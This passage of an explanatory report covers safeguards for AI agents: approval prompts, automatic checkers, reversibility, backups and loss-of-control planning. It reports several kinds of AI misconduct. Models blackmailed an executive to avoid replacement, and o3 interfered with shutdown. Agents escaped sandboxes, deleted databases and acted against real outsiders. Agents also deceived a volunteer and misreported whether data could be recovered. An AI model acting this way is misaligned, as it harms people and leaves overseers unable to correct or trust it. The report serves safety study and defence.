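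Many users eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 80 of the 290 reports involved a user who had let the agent proceed without asking.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users let an agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

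Interrupting works well if the damage is slow or easy to reverse. Yue was watching her agent and still could not stop it in time. Anthropic also found that people were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

Most actions may not need much supervision. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. It used an AI model to make these estimates, and the model had incomplete information about what customers' systems did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action because they would cause friction without necessarily adding safety. The company benefits commercially if its agents run longer without interruption, but its experiment supports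 the argument.

### Replacing some prompts with automatic checks

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team customers. It decides which actions may go ahead in three steps:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do changes to files inside the project.
2. A fast AI check examines everything else and stops anything that looks suspicious.
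3. A slower check considers each stopped action more carefully, then allows or blocks it.

The checker receives what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

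Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but accepted too little evidence that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Like the agent, the checker therefore has to work out what a vague instruction allows.

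Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work. The figures also depend on an AI model's grading of the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

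### Fewer prompts on riskier actions

Asking the user for confirmation less often can be safer. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. If it asks about every action, the user soon stops reading the prompts and catches only 10% of the harmful ones. If it asks about only the 50 riskiest, which include 4 of the harmful ones, the user reads more carefully and catches 70% of those 4.

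| | Prompts on all 1,000 actions | Prompts on the 50 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the user is asked about | 5 | 4 |
| Share the user catches | 10% | 70% |
| Harmful actions stopped, on average | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Prompts for each harmful action stopped | 2,000 | about 18 |

With the shorter list, the user stops more than five times as many harmful actions, even though one harmful action isn't on it. The shorter list does better as long as the user catches more than 12.5% of the 4 harmful actions on it, because 12.5% of 4 is 0.5, the number stopped with the longer list.

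The assumed 70% is generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. At that rate, the 50 prompts would stop about 0.7 harmful actions, only slightly more than asking about everything. Fewer prompts are therefore probably not enough unless the remaining ones also explain the consequences. People do seem able to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although they may often do so because they dislike the plan, not because it is dangerous.

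Which actions trigger a prompt also matters. If the 50 prompts covered only one of the harmful actions, a 70% catch rate would stop an average of 0.7 harmful actions.

An automatic check could cover the other 950 actions. If it caught 80% of harmful actions, it would stop another 0.8 on average, bringing the total to 3.6. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would also block about four harmless actions. Scoped permissions could reduce the harm further. For example, they might make two of the five harmful actions impossible, so nobody would have to read a prompt to stop them.

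### Malicious operators and agents with their own aims

Permissions and confirmation prompts do little against a malicious operator, who grants the permissions and approves the agent's requests himself. Prompts may even help him control an attack, since the people behind the GTG-1002 campaign approved its most important steps. Auto mode is meant never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, but a user can switch the mode off or run the command by hand.

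Permission limits can also stop a malicious user if someone else controls the limits. A bank can cap transfers from an account, and a company can give its employees' agents access only to the records they need. A thief who takes over one of those agents gets a few records instead of the whole database.

The safeguards are more useful against prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models with the permission checks switched off, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Scoped permissions would limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, an agent that can email only the 200 people on the theatre's Friday list can't send the list to a stranger.

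A limit enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so it also restricts an agent that is pursuing its own goal. Anthropic lists this as one of four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous. The company said it did not currently see this in practice, but that blocking the action works whatever the reason.

Such an agent might describe its request misleadingly or split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. The facts in a confirmation prompt should therefore come from the system the agent is trying to use, as the file name does in YoloFS. YoloFS also prevents the agent from changing its own rules or approving its own requests.

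Even these limits fail if the agent gets around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandbox and used stolen credentials, so they were no longer restricted to the access OpenAI had given them. Expiry dates would help by limiting how long a stolen credential works.

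## Making agents' actions reversible and repairing the damage

Some mistakes will get past every permission limit and confirmation prompt. How much harm they do depends largely on whether anyone can undo them. Before an agent starts work, operators can prepare ways to reverse its mistakes.

### Four grades of reversibility

An action's grade depends on what people can do about it afterwards:

- Full undo: the earlier state comes back and nobody loses anything else.
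- Undo at a cost: the earlier state comes back, but only with money, time or another person's help.
- Compensation only: the result stands, but a payment or a correction makes up for some of it.
- No repair: nothing gives the victims back what they lost.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a similar scale. They count an action as fully undoable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

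| Action | Usual grade | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | Full undo, if an earlier version exists | A colleague has edited the file since |
| Deleting a record | Full undo, if the user can restore a complete copy | The only copy was in the same database |
| Paying an invoice | Undo at a cost, if the recipient or bank returns the money | The recipient has disappeared with it |
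| Sending an email | Compensation only, usually a correction | The message is still waiting in the outbox, or it contains a secret |
| Publishing private data | No repair | Nobody saw the page before it came down |

Waghmare and Sufi classify any message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. That seems too strict for an email with the wrong meeting time, but right for one containing a patient's test results.

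An action's name is often not enough to grade how reversible it is. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in an editor with formatting.

### How many actions are irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 21.5% of them irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions in real use, the figure was 0.8%. The two figures are compatible because agents may use reversible tools far more often, for example reading files hundreds of times for every email they send.

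Both figures are uncertain. The tool labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, he agreed with only 75 and gave 67 a worse grade. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were software engineering, where saved versions are common, so the share of irreversible actions may rise as agents do more work in other fields. Even 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions.

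### Delays, caps, versions and backups

Delayed deletion gives the owner time to notice a mistake:

1. The agent asks a hosting company to delete a database.
2. The company takes the database out of use but keeps the data.
3. The company notifies the owner and starts a timer.
4. The owner can cancel the deletion until the timer runs out, when the company erases the data.

The hosting company Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not deletions by software that sent it commands directly. In April 2026, an agent sent such a command and deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Railway then extended the delay to direct commands (Railway, 2026).

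Staged execution holds changes before they take effect. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how Railway collects proposed changes and shows them together, so that a person can discard some before applying the rest. A bank can do the same for a payment with a cooling-off period, holding it for a day before sending it.

Spending caps limit how much there is to repair. If an agent can spend $500 a day and a bookkeeper checks its payments once a week, a mistake can cost up to $3,500 before anyone notices. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests a similar limit on orders per hour, in case an agent orders thousands of a part instead of one.

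Version history lets a user restore an earlier copy of a file, but doing so can erase work other people have added since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four test files, made a later edit to a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions removed the agent's change and kept the later edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

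Backups need to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate account whose password it never has. The command that deleted PocketOS's database also appeared to delete its backups. Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

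### Undoing a chain of actions

Agents often take several steps that depend on one another. Suppose an agent opens a customer account, issues an invoice and charges the customer's card, all for the wrong person. The usual way to undo such a sequence is to record an opposite action for each step and run these in reverse order. The agent refunds the card, cancels the invoice and then closes the account. If it closed the account first, it might have nowhere to record the refund.

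*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that undo an agent's actions by taking opposite ones. SagaLLM prepares the opposite actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a list of what the agent has done and has a separate agent undo it. Both depend on the opposite actions being available and working, so they can't reverse a purchase if the shop refuses refunds.

Repairing the damage from an agent's actions requires reversing their effects as well as returning the agent to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always remove recent events from an agent's context, but can only partly reverse what the agent did to the outside world. An agent that no longer has a record of charging a card may charge it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to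 use.

Double charges can also happen when a service carries out a request but the connection drops before it can confirm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault on 12 business tasks, using two small language models. The agents completed 83.5% of the runs without a fault. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with the fault, the agents completed only 46.7%. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of all runs with the fault.

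One solution is an idempotency key, a code that identifies the request. A service that supports these keys acts only once, even if it receives the same code twice. On the three tasks with such services, agents using the keys recovered every time without duplicating anything. Across all 12 tasks, they still duplicated an action in 45.4% of runs because most of the services ignored the keys, so an operator can't solve this problem alone.

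Agents also rarely repair their own mistakes unprompted. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs after something had gone wrong. Showing a model a particular earlier state and telling it to return there raised its success rate more than tenfold. But a poor recovery attempt could leave the agent worse off, so an operator should have a tested recovery procedure and not just ask the agent to fix things.

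### A database restored in 24 hours

Two measures describe a recovery. Recovery time is how long the system takes to work again after the loss. The data-loss window is the time between the last usable copy and the loss, and anything people added in that time is missing after the recovery.

In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, while it was meant to be removing duplicate resources. The person who ran the site tells the story as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*:

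- At about 11 p.m. on Thursday, the agent deleted the database and its automatic backups. The last backup dated from 2 a.m.
- At about midnight, the operator paid Amazon, which hosted the site, for faster support.
- At about 12.30 a.m., Amazon found a copy that the operator could not see.
- At about 10 p.m. on Friday, the site was working again, with 1,943,200 rows in one table of student answers.

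Recovery therefore took about 24 hours. If Amazon restored the 2 a.m. backup, the data-loss window was about 21 hours, but the operator does not report how much work students submitted in that time.

The operator has since added backups that don't disappear with the database. Every night, software takes 20 to 30 minutes to build a working copy from the latest backup, then checks that it can read the data. After another deletion, the operator could switch to this copy instead of waiting a day for Amazon.

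That would shorten the recovery time but not the data-loss window, because the copy would still date from 2 a.m. If students submitted 100 answers an hour, a deletion at 11 p.m. would lose 2,100 of them. Hourly backups would limit the loss to about 100.

### Why repair depends least on the source

A backup doesn't have to influence anyone's behaviour to work, unlike a penalty or a clearer instruction. DataTalks.Club could have restored its database in the same way if a thief had deleted it.

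Redundancy, or keeping a second way to do something important, also helps whatever the source of the harm. Jackson suggests that people who let an agent manage their money keep some in an account it can't use. They could then still pay their bills if the agent was hijacked, made a mistake or moved the money for its own purposes. A compensation fund can also pay a victim before anyone has established why an agent acted.

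Suppose a company expects ten data losses a year, each costing $100,000. Attackers cause five, faulty delegation causes four and an agent's own goal causes one. A law that halves the attacks would save $250,000 a year, while backups that recover 80% of every loss would save $800,000.

The source still matters if someone or something is trying to prevent the repair. A malicious operator may delete the backups first, and so may an agent whose aim depends on the data staying lost. If that happened in three of the six cases that don't come from faulty delegation, the backups would save $560,000. Keeping them in storage that nobody can erase for a fixed period would recover much of the lost savings. The company would also have to shut out the attacker or agent before restoring anything, or it might lose the data again.

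Damage is harder to repair when it happens slowly. If an agent changes a few records a day for 60 days and the company keeps backups for only 30, every backup contains some false records. An attacker might do this deliberately, but an agent that misunderstood an instruction could do the same harm if nobody noticed.

Some harms have no remedy beyond compensation, whatever their source, so the actions that cause them need to be prevented. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a patient's leaked diagnosis private again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that operates a robot and physically harms somebody.

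### Cost, delay and carelessness

Making agents' actions reversible costs money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the control that needs the most support from the surrounding software, since every service the agent uses has to offer a way to reverse its actions. Other businesses may also resist, because an online shop, for example, can't easily predict its sales if customers' agents keep cancelling orders. But some protection is cheap. DataTalks.Club keeps the nightly copy of its database switched off, so it pays only for storage.

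Delays can defeat the purpose of using an agent, as when a payment for concert tickets waits a day and the tickets sell out in ten minutes. Operators can delay only the actions that are hard to reverse, but this may save fewer interruptions than they hope. Waghmare and Sufi applied their grades to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing. Saving copies of private files before the agent changed them would have removed only one of those requests.

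The ability to undo damage can also make people careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if somebody else pays to reverse mistakes, developers may put less effort into oversight and users may watch their agents less closely. It suggests using insurance terms to address this. For example, a user who has to pay the first $200 of every reversal still has a reason to check what the agent is doing. The operator of DataTalks.Club admits relying too much on automatic backups without fully testing whether they could be restored. Regular restore tests would have shown that this confidence was misplaced before the agent deleted anything.

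## Preparing for agents that pursue goals nobody gave them

After an agent makes an ordinary mistake, a company can restore its files and carry on. An agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it may repeat the damage or interfere with the repair. How much to spend on preparing for such agents depends partly on how good the evidence is that they exist.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In experiments for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. Each model could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they closed off other ways to prevent the replacement, for instance by implying that the rest of the board could not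 be reached.

They varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal they had assigned to the model, usually to serve American interests. In a second scenario, a rival company asked the model for confidential blueprints. Each model went through each version 100 times. The table gives the results for five models, and its last row averages the published rates for all 16.

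| Model | Blackmail, with an assigned goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with only the threat | Leaked blueprints, with only the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| All 16 models | 62% | 33% | 60% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak.

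The best evidence about self-originated goals comes from the runs in which the model was threatened with replacement but had no assigned goal to protect. In the other runs, the model was pursuing a goal the researchers had given it, so the harm would count as faulty delegation. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed without an assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of the runs without one, although the emails stated that its replacement had the same priorities. Handling email does not require an agent to stay in service, so staying in service looks more like the model's own aim. However, Anthropic could not tell how much self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and suspicion of the setup each contributed to the behaviour.

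Written rules helped only partly. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. Artificial scenarios may therefore understate the danger, but this is weak evidence about how the model would behave in a real company, because its stated belief may have little to do with what it does.

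These models are now old. According to a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog, the company has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but the post also describes simulations in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program. A model that does well on a well-known test may still misbehave in a new one.

### The case for doubt

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, mostly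 repeated requests for an orange.

Anecdotes about AI can mislead in the same way. The well-known story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker into solving a CAPTCHA often leaves out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived settings. A scenario that pressures a model and removes every other option may show that the model can produce blackmail, but not how likely it is to do so in ordinary work. A frightening story can also make an unremarkable result look dangerous. If a researcher tells a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, and the model wavers, people may call this resistance to shutdown. But a model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then said another was better, and nobody would find that alarming.

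The role-play objection is that a model's words and actions as a threatened email assistant may not predict what it does elsewhere. A model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage.

Some of these criticisms don't fit the blackmail experiments very well. Anthropic used control conditions and many runs, and the threat-only version removed the conflicting instruction. The objection about contrived settings does apply, and Anthropic largely concedes it. Anthropic revised the scenarios until its own models misbehaved more often, and it knew of no such case in real use. The results support the claim that some models released by mid-2025 would harm an employer to avoid replacement if a scenario left them few alternatives, but they don't show how often this would happen in real offices.

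Summerfield and colleagues do not argue that AI systems can't scheme. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

### Unscripted behaviour in AISI's tests

A year later, their own institute found deception that nobody had written into a scenario. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test.

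| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute still considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

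Mythos 5 went outside the test in 21% of its runs, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and later agents used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind.

These tests were less contrived than the blackmail scenario, since the internet and the volunteer were real. But they provide less evidence that an agent had a goal of its own, because AISI concluded that the agent was trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, though in others it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and AISI could not establish when it understood that they were real. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*,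 calls this "genie behavior". The term fits faulty delegation, because genies in stories grant wishes in ways nobody wanted.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This is a judgement about what could happen, and starting such a group is easier than keeping it going once staff look for it. The study relied partly on information that the companies don't publish, so outsiders can't fully check it.

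None of these results establishes that an agent in ordinary use has pursued a lasting goal of its own. They do justify inexpensive precautions, especially ones that also protect against criminals and mistakes. The case for expensive measures that would help only against agents' own goals is weaker and depends more on how capable people expect future agents to become.

### Keeping accounts, money and computing from agents without owners

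An agent that nobody is directing still needs a computer to run on, and usually accounts and money. Renting eight processors at $3 an hour each, for example, would cost $17,280 for a 30-day month. If hosting companies and banks accept only customers with a verified owner, the agent has to find a person willing to act for it, or steal what it needs. Agent identifiers would help these companies recognise an agent whose owner has withdrawn permission.

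Such checks would slow down legitimate businesses whose agents rent computers automatically. They would also fail if a rogue agent used an honest customer's account. A company can look for such misuse of its account by reviewing its bills for computing that no employee recognises. This costs little and could also reveal a human thief.

Operators can also limit the information an agent can see. Anthropic recommends considering which people need to know that information. An email assistant that could not open the executive's private messages would have had nothing to threaten him with. For the same reason, it seems sensible to keep plans for replacing an agent out of the messages it reads.

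The wording of a goal also affects how an agent behaves. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight assigned goals. The model leaked documents in 84% of runs when told to promote individual autonomy, but in only 2% when told to put ethical principles first. Operators should probably avoid telling an agent to achieve something at all costs, even if the agent is slightly less persistent as a result.

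### Signs that control is weakening

An agent that pursues goals nobody gave it may still behave well in every test before release. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares such an agent to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the company's aims. The survey's claim that no test before release can detect this threat is true only because the survey defines the threat as one that passes those tests. Better tests could still catch some agents that would pass today's. But the comparison is a good reason to keep monitoring agents after release.

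Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose what to watch for. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and borrow their method from Cold War intelligence officers, who looked for troop movements and other signs of an attack. An indicator is something that would be worrying if it happened. An indication is evidence that it has happened. They list seven indicators:

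- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable people, or of the staff in charge;
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out something important;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong aim because it produced good results in training;
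- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

A computer game provides a simple example of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the AI ignored it and kept going right.

The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
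| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

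Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the level in February 2026. AISI's later incident shows how hard it would be to agree on a level. The incident happened during a test, which suggests level 1, but it arguably combined deception, manipulation and unauthorised use of resources, which is a sign of level 4. A government that wants to attach emergency powers to these levels would first have to decide how many of the signs each level requires, and whether a test that reaches real people still counts as controlled.

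The indicators also don't identify the source of a harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database at Replit as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming, partly because the agent created thousands of false records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. But an agent might also do both because it is bad at its job. An indicator should therefore lead to an investigation, and perhaps a temporary restriction, before anyone concludes that an agent has goals of its own.

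Secure systems are useful even while people are still arguing about why an agent acted as it did. In AISI's case, the volunteer reviewed the code as a careful maintainer would review any stranger's. Another member of the public suspected some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither needed to know that an AI had written the code. AISI warns that several cases were close calls, because the outcome depended on somebody's vigilance and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

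### Gruetzemacher's plan for regaining control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what to do when an AI system is already operating outside anyone's control. It focuses on catastrophes, but parts of the plan also suit smaller incidents.

The first step is to separate cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult from those where it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only if people can still regain control, so the second kind has to be prevented.

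The second step is to decide whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is, Gruetzemacher calls the case adversarial and recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they confirm the threat is gone. If the trouble comes from systems interacting too quickly or from people depending on them too much, he calls it accidental and recommends circuit breakers. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast.

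The third step is containment. An AI system operating worldwide depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, so responders restrict some of these. The severity of the incident determines how far they go:

| Class | If the AI is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches and points where a person must approve |
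| 1: significant restrictions | Cutting off networks and computing | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries |

Containment only stops the AI from spreading or doing more harm. The fourth step, neutralisation, removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions, since otherwise the AI could start again. AISI faced a small version of this problem in its incident. Ending the runs stopped the agents, but their accounts and materials were still online, and other agents had already used some of them. AISI worked with GitHub, the website where the agents had left these accounts and materials, to remove them.

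The last step is recovery. Repairing the damage done by the response could be the larger part of this work, because a long power cut would affect hospitals, water and food supplies. Gruetzemacher estimates that class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people. He therefore wants officials to use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause.

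This is why he also recommends resilience, or preparation before an incident. Suppose closing a region's data centres would cost $2 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if the AI is as dangerous as officials fear. Closing them is worthwhile on average if the chance of that danger is above 4%. If hospitals and shops had prepared to work without the data centres, closing them might cost only $500 million. The threshold would then fall to 1%, so officials could act earlier and on weaker evidence.

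Another kind of resilience would prevent impossible cases from arising. Gruetzemacher suggests that power stations keep a physical off switch that nobody can bypass over a network, and that robots stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their authorisation. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not need to outsmart the AI.

The plan does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what is happening. He acknowledges this gap, but it is a large one because the choice between escalation and circuit breakers depends on both. His two categories also do not clearly cover an agent like the one that deceived the volunteer, which adapted to obstacles as an adversary would, but to finish its assigned task. In the first hours of a response, it matters more whether an agent is working around the defences than where its goal came from.

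### Telling the people affected

AISI's incident had three delays that can occur in any such case. The agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July 2026. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first act. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and spent the following hours and days reviewing the records. Before publishing their account, they told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users involved, and contacted other people affected.

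Different measures shorten each delay. AISI had relied on general security monitoring and is now adding real-time monitoring of its tests. Preserved logs make the review faster. The delay in telling victims depends mostly on a decision that an organisation can make in advance, for example by promising to warn anyone affected within 24 hours of confirming an act against them. A company may want to wait until it understands why its agent acted, but a victim can replace a password or reject a piece of code without knowing the reason.

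An organisation that finds its own agent's misconduct can at least tell the victim whose agent it was. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim discovered the attack first and spent days not knowing where it came from.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House to ensure that companies can stop their own models. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

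These companies would have to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut a model down completely. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to slow it, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve records, including the model. These records would help investigators rerun an agent, which they could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face case.

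Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and ignoring a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, the smallest company covered would owe a year's revenue from its models after 25 days. The penalty gives the company a strong reason to obey, but it wouldn't stop the AI from resisting.

Semafor raises this objection, saying that capable models may know that people can switch them off and may try to resist, and that researchers have already caught some trying. In one set of tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models still interfered, but less often. This suggests that conflicting instructions of the kind Summerfield and colleagues describe caused part of the problem, although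 the remaining cases are harder to explain that way.

The objection applies mainly to a switch that needs the model's cooperation. If a developer stops running a model on its own computers, every agent that depends on those computers stops, whatever the model was trying to do. The switch fails if a working copy of the model exists somewhere else, and the developer of a downloadable model can't recall the copies people already have. A useful law would require companies to test the switch regularly with the model running, and to keep the controls where its agents can't reach them. Hosting companies would need a way to carry out the same shutdown order, in case a copy was running on their machines.

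A shutdown also harms people who depend on the model. A hospital whose scheduling agent stops without warning needs another way to book patients. The bill's graduated measures could reduce this harm, because the department could limit one dangerous use without switching off everything else. Like the Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill has a deadline of early January 2027.

### Whether penalties can deter an AI

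Gruetzemacher argues that resilience could itself deter an AI from trying to take control, because the AI would be less certain of succeeding and would expect a strong response. This assumes that the AI plans ahead, estimates its chances and cares about what happens if it fails.

Even an AI that fits this description may have nothing to lose. An AI that already expects to be replaced today faces the obvious penalty, being switched off, even if it behaves well. If resisting gives it even a 5% chance of continuing, and continuing is all its aim requires, resisting is the better choice. Gruetzemacher himself notes that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

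One response is to train agents to obey the law for its own sake. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even on the orders of the people they work for. The law would then impose duties on agents without necessarily giving them rights. Such an agent should refuse a fraudster's order and should not hack a server to book a class.

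This proposal assumes that developers can choose an AI's goals, or at least make obedience to the law outweigh the others. It does not require the AI to fear punishment. But if training can produce a goal that nobody chose, it can also produce an agent that obeys the law only in situations like those it trained on. The blackmail experiments give some reason for concern, since Claude Opus 4 often broke a direct rule, though instructing a model is not the same as training it. There would also be disputes about whose law applies when an agent works in several countries. And an agent can do a lot of harm without breaking any law.

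In 2024, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over wrongs done to them. They were concerned with capable systems that have their own goals. If people can switch off such a system whenever they like, and it can harm them, each side may do better by acting against the other first. With these rights, an AI could achieve some of its goals through trade, and it would lose future trade if it attacked its partners.

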